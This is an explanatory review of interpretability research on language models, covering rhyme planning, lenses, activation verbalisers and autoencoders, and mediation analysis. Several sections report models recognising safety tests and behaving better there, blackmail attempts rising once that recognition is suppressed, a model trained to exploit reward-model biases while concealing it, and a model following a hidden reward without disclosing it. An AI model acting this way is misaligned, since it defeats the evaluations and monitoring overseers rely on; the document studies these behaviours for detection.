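In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers injected features for "rabbit" and "green", and the model ended its line with the matching word in 70% of cases. For example, the model originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with the "rabbit" feature, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

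The 70% measures how often researchers could impose an ending, not how often the model plans one. Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", so the injection overrode the rhyme. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence about the original run, because it removes something the model had computed without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have failed to capture such features, or the model may not have planned.

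### Rhymes in other models

In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues used steering instead of transcoders to test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activation for lines with one rhyme from the average for lines with another, then added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

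Steering changed the rhyme in every model when applied to the last word of the first line. At the newline, it had a strong effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. The edit at the last word is harder to interpret because it resembles a change to the prompt. If the model processes "wing" as a word that rhymes with "light", it will end the next line with a rhyme for "light", even if it selects that rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

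Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the models wrote the middle of the second line to prepare for its ending. They deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model complete what was left. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal. That conclusion may be too strong, because rhyming words can also be related in meaning. A line about the moon may lead to "night" or "light" whether or not the model was preparing for a rhyme.

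Hanna and Ameisen found little such preparation in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, features that signal the approaching end of a line direct attention back to the end of the first line, which supplies the rhyme. Changing the rhyme features at that position produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. But the rewritten second line was no better than the original at leading to that rhyme. Here, the steering continued while the model chose the last word, which could have hidden a small advantage. Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, so the disagreement probably comes more from the tests than from the models.

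The evidence is clearer over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen found that when Qwen3-14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" make "an" more likely than "a". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where a model had failed made it more likely. The effect was much weaker when they held the other features fixed, so part of it ran through separate features for the articles. Models with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer always chose "a". However, Maar and colleagues could shift the choice of article in all 23 of their models by steering them toward a different noun.

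### Reading the rhyme and using it

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what probes could read at the newline with what the model used. On ordinary text, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a baseline based only on token frequency. In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the newline on average, and probes at the newline predicted it far better. This could still reflect the prompt, because a first line ending in "fright" narrows the possible rhymes.

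They therefore replaced the activations at one position, in all layers at once, with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. The table shows how often the model then switched to that rhyme:

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The newline had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B. Five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the newline accounted for about 90% of that effect. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, the rhyme could be decoded at the newline, but the models apparently used the information at the last word instead. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. The exact percentages are uncertain because Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, but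 the contrast between the models is large.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the same effect in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, injecting a word's feature at the newline made that word the first of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which opens with the injected word and keeps the poem's original rhyme.

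Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, which might miss a more abstract plan. Jacopin therefore also replaced the newline's whole activation in Gemma-2-2B with the one from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. Because Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger than the models tested, Jacopin thinks these results limit how far the Claude finding generalises but do not refute it.

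### When to call it a plan

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a word or concept must cause the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later, and must also cause the model to write words before it that suit it. They illustrate the second condition with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A representation of Austin at the word "Texas" might cause the model to write "Austin" later, but the model would write "is" even without that representation, so this would not be planning.

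The experiments on rhyme suggest stricter requirements for showing that a representation guides where a text is heading. The representation should appear in an ordinary run, and removing it should change the text, since injecting a word shows only what the model can be made to do. An edit should also affect more than the next token, which Jacopin's injections at the newline did not. Finally, the words written under steering should lead to the new ending more often than the original words do, even after the steering stops.

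The "rabbit" couplet is the strongest evidence that activations show where a text is heading. The features for "rabbit" appeared before the line was written, and suppressing them changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. The new words, "a powerful", suit the new ending, "habit", much better than "like a starving" would. "An accountant" is a good example of planning over two tokens. For most open models, the couplet experiments support the weaker claim that the model keeps the required rhyme available and uses it when it reaches the end of the line.

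"Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline, so the model's plan was closer to a list of candidates than to a final decision. A couplet is also unusually predictable because a rhyme is due at a known place. Most answers have no such fixed point, so evidence that a model prepares a rhyme does not show that it prepares the conclusion of an argument several paragraphs ahead.

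## Can activations be put into words?

Ma and Rui trained their probes on rhymes, so the probes could predict a coming rhyme. Researchers who don't know what an activation contains need a tool that isn't limited to one property. The simplest of these tools is a single matrix. The most elaborate are language models that write several paragraphs about one activation, which makes them easier to use but harder to check.

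### Three lenses

A model's last step multiplies the final residual vector by a matrix W, which has one row for every token. In 2020, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, which applies the same matrix to the vector h after an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped computing there:

logit lens scores = W h

As Barez and colleagues note, this assumes that h is already in the format the output layer expects. The assumption works best near the end of the network. The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues, adds a learned correction for each layer:

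tuned lens scores = W (A h + b)

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b until the resulting probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones. The correction can use any correlation that helps predict the next token.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is based on causal effects instead. Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change in h at position t would shift the final residual vector at that position and at every later position t′. They average these effects over positions and a thousand texts to get one matrix per layer:

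J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens scores = W J h

(This leaves out a normalisation step.) A high score for a word means that activations pointing in this direction tend to make the model produce that word, immediately or later. Averaging over many texts removes most of the effects specific to any single text.

One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completes with "8". For a simplified version, suppose that the activation in a middle layer is (2, 1, 0), where the first number carries "spider" and the second signals that a number should come next. Suppose also that in the last layer, the same three places hold the scores for "of", "spider" and "8". With some invented weights for the tuned and Jacobian lenses, the scores might be:

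| Lens | "of" | "spider" | "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned | 0 | 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0 | 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 3 |
| Jacobian | 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 |

The logit lens gives "of" because it decodes the middle layer's activation as if it were in the last layer's format. The tuned lens correctly predicts "8" but doesn't show the step that led to it. The Jacobian lens gives "spider" because in most texts this activation would make the model more likely to mention a spider, and few texts require a number of legs.

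In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in intermediate layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output on prompts like this one. The logit lens did better than in the invented example and captured much of the same structure as the Jacobian lens, though less reliably in early layers.

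The Jacobian lens's readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just show the next token. The lens also reads only single tokens, so "photo" might be part of "photoperiodism" or another word, as Barez and colleagues point out. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the single-token limit by deriving a direction from the text of a whole phrase and comparing it with the activation.

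### Swapping one word for another

The Jacobian lens gives every token a direction v in activation space, which researchers can also use for interventions. To replace "spider" with "ant", Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each direction the activation contains, c(spider) and c(ant), and exchange the two amounts:

h′ = h + (c(ant) − c(spider)) v(spider) + (c(spider) − c(ant)) v(ant)

Making this swap at every position changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6". In a rhyming couplet, "fight" was readable from the model's activations at the start of the second line, which the model ended with "coming fight". Swapping "fight" with "light" made the model end the line with "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

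On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps made the predicted answer the model's first choice in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked only because the direction for "spider" itself contains a little of "8".

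Another experiment tested how much of the relevant information the lens captures. Gurnee and colleagues represented each intermediate concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it, without using the lens. They then split this representation into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically explained 10% to 15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it as predicted in 28%, and in 6% when they held the lens part at its original values. For these questions, most of the information that affected the answer was in the lens part.

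A word can be readable from a model's activations in two tasks but affect the output in only one. In eight passages whose language was obvious but never named, the name of the language appeared in the lens readings about equally often in every task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, and also when it had to name a famous author in that language, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But after the swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence. A successful swap therefore shows that the model uses the word in the task tested, but doesn't show whether it uses the word in other tasks.

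Removing the strongest lens directions had similarly uneven effects. The heaviest removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice knowledge questions. Performance on mathematics problems declined much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

The last of these interventions used a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The fall is partly a direct effect of the method, because the removed directions promote such words. The rise in blackmail is better evidence that recognising the test had influenced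 the model's behaviour. The model still refused on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs.

### Asking a language model about an activation

A list of words such as "leverage", "threat" and "shutdown" doesn't show how they are related. To get sentences, researchers use a language model to describe the activation. In Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, this can be the model under study. Researchers give it a prompt that establishes a pattern of repetition, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and replace the activation at the question mark with the one they want to interpret. The model's continuation serves as the description. Patchscopes uses activation patching for a different purpose and needs no training. But the model has never had to process such a transplanted activation, and Barez and colleagues warn that the description may distort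 or lose important information.

LatentQA (Pan and colleagues) addresses this problem by training a verbaliser, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. The training examples come from prompts with a known effect, such as an instruction to show a little triumphant hubris in the next reply. Researchers save an activation from each prompt and train the verbaliser to answer a question about how the assistant will reply. Activation oracles (Karvonen and colleagues) extend this approach with more varied training data, so that a researcher can ask any question about an activation.

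Activation oracles' answers are not yet dependable. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list hallucinations and vagueness among the oracles' problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They changed the training data, supplied activations from more layers and changed how the activations enter the oracle. They report that the oracles became much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

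### Training a translator and checking it

Question-answering verbalisers can learn only from cases where researchers already know the right answer. Natural language autoencoders avoid this requirement. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads the description and tries to recover the activation. If R(z) is its attempt, training minimises

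loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

The researchers report the share of variation that the reconstruction explains:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h(mean)|²)

If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing the mean would give an FVE of 0.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of text fragments and trained both copies on these. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to small reconstruction errors, while the reconstructor learned to use those descriptions better. The final FVE was 0.6 to 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

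This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the verbaliser could in principle learn a code that only the reconstructor can decode. A penalty for drifting too far from ordinary text discourages this. The researchers also tested for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

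The verbaliser, unlike an activation oracle, receives no question that could suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for comparison, simply rewording the questions raised or lowered their scores by up to 10%. When asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

### Invented details and edited descriptions

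The autoencoder's descriptions also contain made-up details. For the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions included false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce.

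General claims about a text's subject were more often right than claims about names or quotations. Claims were also more often right when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes. They could test this rule only on claims about the text, because they had no independent record of what the model was "thinking".

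They could test whether the descriptions were connected to the model's behaviour by editing them. At the line break in the couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version of the description and added the difference, Δ, to the real activation:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

h′ = h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|

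With a large enough α, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description worked on Haiku 3.5 but had no effect on Opus 4.6.

In another test, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always chose an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the model's activations at a single token. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector. The result is better evidence than the mouse example, where the edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and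 the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

These edits show that the reconstructor can turn words into vectors that affect the model in the expected way. They are weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, for the same reason that injecting a rhyme is weak evidence of a plan.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

In one run of the blackmail scenario, which tests Claude's behaviour, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

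To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had another model grade the descriptions. They counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model's output never mentioned suspecting a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and below 1% in ordinary conversations.

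Because one description in 50 is enough to count a transcript as aware, rare errors can produce high rates. If each description had a 0.5% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and the errors were independent, about 22% of transcripts would count as aware. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that such errors are rare there, but they may be more common in texts that look like exam questions. The measure can also miss awareness, since in the blackmail scenario it was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates only for comparisons, not as estimates of how strongly the model believes anything.

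They also tried to change the model's awareness of being tested. Steering it toward or away from that idea moved the measure in the expected direction. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argues that this state need not be a belief. An activation that registers artificial wording or a benchmark's layout would also track that difference. This objection seems right. To show that the model treated the situation as a test, researchers would need to link the state to the model's behavior, as Gurnee and colleagues began to do in Sonnet 4.5.

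### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions in an auditing exercise. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about a supposed Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour.

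Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without it succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools, according to Anthropic. The autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the target's training data, but it did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data, where a search for "reward model" often turned up the invented study almost at once.

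The autoencoder's training data contained none of the invented documents, but its two parts started as copies of the target, so their weights already held knowledge of the study. The verbaliser might have supplied some of that knowledge instead of finding it in the activation. But the result doesn't look like simple recall, because what the verbaliser wrote depended on which activation it received. Autoencoders for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias. Whether the knowledge came from the verbaliser or the activation hardly matters to an auditor, because either source exposes the motive, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what guided a particular answer.

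### Reading the state or recovering the prompt

The most serious objection to all trained verbalisers is that they could infer a plausible story about the model from the prompt. An activation usually contains a lot of information about the text so far, so a verbaliser could recover the gist of the prompt and reason from that. In the blackmail scenario, someone who saw only the emails might well suspect a constructed test. A verbaliser could write the same thing even if the model had not represented the scenario as a test. Linear probes are less exposed to this problem because they can't make such inferences.

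Some training methods even encourage it. Researchers may first train oracles to reproduce the text that came before an activation, to prepare them for answering questions. After a lot of this training, some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' oracles tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question. The autoencoder's first training stage also starts from the text. Claude Opus 4.5 saw only a fragment and was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at that point. The researchers concede that this introduces unknown biases.

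A high FVE doesn't rule out the objection, because the reconstructor is built from the model's own layers, and reading a good summary may put it in a state similar to the one the original text produced. Imitating summaries already gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and some of the later improvement may have come from better summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tracked the autoencoders using tasks with known answers, such as identifying a user's occupation from context, but they acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of them.

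Barez and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Li and colleagues and by Jakkli and colleagues, as evidence that such shortcuts are severe and widespread in existing verbalisers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes research showing that one can solve existing verbaliser benchmarks from the conversation, without any activations, and that verbalisers' descriptions often reflect their own knowledge instead of the other model's. It also cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning raised the FVE but made the descriptions no better, or even worse, at revealing behaviours that researchers had implanted.

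### Tests that the prompt alone cannot pass

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an autoencoder cannot copy a whole long prompt, because its descriptions are shorter than 500 tokens. But the objection would still hold if the autoencoder copied only the gist.

Comparing an autoencoder's descriptions of activations with the text itself is more informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to identify hidden attributes of texts, such as an essay writer's native language, from either the text or descriptions of four to eight activations from it. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. The descriptions evidently contain information that the model doesn't readily extract by reading the text. Part of the advantage may come from the extra training of the verbaliser, which writes the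 descriptions, and the experiment doesn't show that the model used the attributes when generating text.

A more direct test is to compare two models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and had a verbaliser describe the difference. If both models read the same text, the subtraction should remove much of what the text alone contributed. For most of the altered models, the descriptions revealed the secret word.

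The verbalisers could also identify the purpose of a model's additional training before the model had generated any tokens. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt. At those positions the model had not yet read the prompt, so the verbalisers could not have inferred the answer from it.

These results are strong evidence that verbalisers can report something other than the prompt. The test works because the prompt doesn't contain the secret word or training objective. But when a verbaliser describes a model as suspicious while the model is reading suspicious emails, it could have inferred the suspicion from the emails. Subtracting another model's activations may not rule this out if both models react to the emails in the same way.

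## Is an internal account fuller than input attribution?

A verbaliser can write several sentences about one activation, while input attribution gives one number for each word of the prompt. The sentences look like a fuller explanation, but a long description may be false, or may concern something that hardly affected the output. It helps to split "fuller" into four tests:

- Steps: does the account name what the model computed between prompt and output?
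- Causal support: has someone changed the thing it names and seen the output change as the account predicts?
- Coverage: how much of the effect runs through the things it names?
- Prediction: does it get new cases right, meaning cases that researchers did not use to build it?

An account can do well on one test and badly on another. Lindsey and colleagues swapped "Texas" features for "California" ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This gave causal support for a named step, but the graph also contained a path that bypassed the state, so the account's coverage remained uncertain. Integrated gradients scores add up to the whole change in the output, but they don't identify any step that produced it.

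### Splitting one effect in two

Internal accounts and input attributions are easiest to compare when they explain the same number. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to do this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They objected that researchers either probed for information inside a model or tested its predictions, without connecting the two.

Causal mediation analysis comes from medical statistics. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect one through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin.

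In one example, Vig and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. On the logit scale, the change is about 4.5. The total effect describes only the influence of the input. Mediation analysis then measures how much of that influence passed through a particular component.

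An invented example shows the arithmetic. A prompt asks which language people speak in the country where Lyon is, and F is logit(French) − logit(Spanish). Replacing Lyon with Seville changes F from 4 to −2. A researcher suspects that one internal state carries the country, and runs the model twice more, each time patching that state with its value from the other prompt:

| City in the prompt | City that the internal state comes from | F |
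|---|---|---|
| Lyon | Lyon | 4 |
| Seville | Lyon | 3 |
| Lyon | Seville | −0.5 |
| Seville | Seville | −2 |

The effects are

total = −2 − 4 = −6

direct = 3 − 4 = −1

indirect = −0.5 − 4 = −4.5

interaction = −6 − (−1) − (−4.5) = −0.5

Input attribution compares only the first and last rows and attributes −6 to the city. The middle rows show that most of this effect passes through the state. With Seville in the prompt but the state still at its Lyon value, "French" is about 20 times as likely as "Spanish". With Lyon in the prompt and only the state changed, "Spanish" is about 1.6 times as likely as "French".

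The interaction is the extra fall in F that occurs only when both the prompt and the state change. It makes the state's share of the effect depend on the starting prompt. Measured from the Lyon prompt, the state accounts for 4.5 of the 6 logits, or 75%. Measured from the Seville prompt, switching the state from its Lyon value to its Seville value lowers F from 3 to −2, which is 5 of the 6 logits, or 83%. Both figures are correct, so anyone who reports only one should state which prompt it was measured from.

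These results score well on causal support and coverage, but they don't establish what the state represents. It might represent the country or only the name of the city. If it represents the country, copying it from a prompt about Bilbao should lower F about as much as copying it from the prompt about Seville. "Direct" means only that an effect bypassed this particular state, so the remaining −1 may have passed through dozens of other steps.

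In several versions of GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network carried much of the gender effect and that some components amplified one another. The total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they found surprising in a nonlinear network. The same patterns appeared in two other models that generate text from left to right and, more weakly, in three that fill in blanks. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, explains that using attention heads as mediators lets the method identify the heads most responsible for the bias in a small GPT-2.

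The interaction may not be small elsewhere. If a backup head takes over when researchers disturb the main one, the separate effects will not sum to the total effect. The analysis also takes more computation than input attribution. Measuring the total effect of one change to the prompt takes two runs of the model. Testing each of the smallest GPT-2's 144 attention heads as a mediator takes up to 288 more, without testing any combinations of heads.

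### Which words moved the probe?

The two accounts can also be combined, because attribution methods work on any number that depends on the prompt, including a probe's score. Occlusion then measures how much a word changed that score, regardless of its effect on the answer.

Suppose a probe for harmful requests gives the prompt "How do I kill a frozen program?" a score of 2. Replacing "kill" with "close" lowers the score to −1, so the choice of word accounts for 3 points. This explains why the probe flagged the prompt but not why the model replied as it did, since the model may help with the frozen program in both cases.

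The researcher needs a mediation analysis to connect the word to the reply. Suppose replacing "kill" lowers the logit difference between refusing and helping by 2. The researcher then keeps "kill" in the prompt and changes the activation only along the probe's direction, by the same amount as the replacement would. If the logit difference falls by 0.6, this direction mediated 30% of the word's effect on refusal.

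The result would be a chain from a word to a readable state to an output, which neither the word's attribution score nor the probe's accuracy provides. The edit has to copy the change that the word caused, because edits that each move a probe's score by 3 points can have quite different effects on the output. A patch along one direction can also work through a dormant pathway, so the chain needs the usual checks. Palit and colleagues' graphs for a probe's score add detail to the start of the chain by showing which features connected the words to the probe.

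### The methods side by side

No kind of method passes all four tests on its own:

| Method | Steps | Causal support | Coverage | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | None | Direct for deletions, but only about the prompt | The whole change in the output, if the scores are complete | Good for similar deletions, unreliable for other changes |
| Probes | A property, which may not be a step | None until someone edits the activation | Unknown | Good on similar data, often poor on new kinds |
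| Steering and patching | A place or direction, whose content needs a hypothesis | Strong for the edit tested | Measurable for one component at a time | Good where swaps succeed across many inputs |
| Feature attribution graphs | Several linked steps | Estimated first, then tested by editing features | Partial, because of error nodes and fixed attention | Good for some edits to the same prompt, seldom tested on others |
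| Lenses and verbalisers | Words or sentences, some of them false | Good for many lens swaps, weaker for edited descriptions | Unknown for most outputs | Some success at revealing hidden motives and secret words |

The coverage column is the easiest to misread, because several impressive figures measure something other than coverage. The corrected model behind a feature attribution graph reproduces the output exactly, but only because researchers add back what the features missed. An autoencoder that explains 70% of the variation in an activation may explain far more or far less than 70% of the output. The Jacobian lens, for example, captured only a small part of the variation in a concept's representation but most of what affected the answer.

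Input attribution has the highest coverage, but only in the sense that its scores add up to the full amount being explained. Patching covers less but explains more of what it covers.

### What only an internal account can supply

Input attribution can miss the difference between two networks that compute the same function by different steps. This may not matter much to someone who cares about behaviour, because such networks will never behave differently. In practice, however, researchers see a model's behaviour on only a limited set of prompts. Two models may agree on every prompt in a test and differ outside it, for example because one of them behaves well only when it recognises a test. The word scores on the test prompts might look much the same for both models. An internal state that distinguishes tests from real use could reveal the difference between them before it appears in their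 behaviour.

A second reason to look inside a model is that it may not write down its reasoning. When a model writes out its working, researchers can trace the influence of each sentence on later ones, as Walker and Ewetz did. If the model does the same work within its layers, there are no sentences to score. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings come from the companies that built the models, but companies have little obvious reason to exaggerate such a weakness.

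Barez and colleagues raise a related worry about deception. They argue that standard safety measures based on behaviour, such as training on human feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, are not robust to a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. They are also unsure whether current internal methods are good enough to make up for this weakness. The limits of behavioural evidence are therefore a reason to examine a model's internals, but they don't show that internal evidence is reliable.

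### A model that recognised its tests

Internal evidence changed a practical conclusion when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the case. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to the post, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

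Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then steered the model away from recognising tests. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, explains the method. The researchers compared activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user" and subtracted the difference while the model worked:

h′ = h − α (h(test) − h(real use))

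where α sets the strength of the edit. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. With it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

This account identifies one internal state but not the steps by which it led to good behaviour. The causal evidence is fairly strong, because the edit changed the behaviour in the expected direction. But a vector that makes a test seem real might also cause misbehaviour by weakening the model's caution in some other way. The DeepMind researchers describe ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of work. Comparing the vector with others of the same size helps, as does checking whether different edits give similar results. In this model, removing lens directions for words such as "fake" also increased misbehaviour.

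It is unknown how much of the model's suspicion the vector captures. The DeepMind researchers write that the vector only partly solved the problem, so the rate in a model with no suspicion may not be 8%. For the same reason, 8% isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. That would be a prediction about new cases, and checking it would require records of real use or tests realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

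One could instead change the input, rewriting the tests until the model no longer recognizes them as tests. The DeepMind researchers think that sufficiently realistic data are very hard to construct, at least in the long term, and that steering has different strengths. A researcher could also combine the two approaches by using the test-awareness direction as a probe, attributing its score to the words of each test, and rewriting the passages that raise the score. If the model then misbehaved at a similar rate without steering, the 8% figure would be much more convincing.

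### Simple methods as competitors

The Sonnet 4.5 study supports work on activations but gives little reason to prefer elaborate methods. Researchers had worked on sparse autoencoders in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts, but the autoencoders did not beat the simple vector.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, had a similar experience. The researchers predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would hold up better on new kinds of data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Their results on making models forget selected knowledge were also poor. Nanda considers autoencoders quite good at suggesting unexpected ideas when researchers don't know what is happening in a model, but says linear probes and steering vectors do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect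 or change.

Whether activations are needed at all is a separate matter. Several studies have compared activation probes with predictions from the text or from other facts about the task. The last column shows how much of the distance between the simpler method and a perfect score the activations made up:

| What researchers predicted | Without activations | With activations | Distance made up |
|---|---|---|---|
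| Ten emotions (accuracy) | 54.6%, from word counts | 63.6% | 20% |
| Sentiment (AUROC) | 0.83, from word counts | 0.97 | 82% |
| Hallucinations in RAGTruth (AUROC) | 0.712, from the type of task | 0.795 | 29% |

The advantage is large for sentiment and modest for the others. It is smaller still for sycophancy in Gemma and for predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly.

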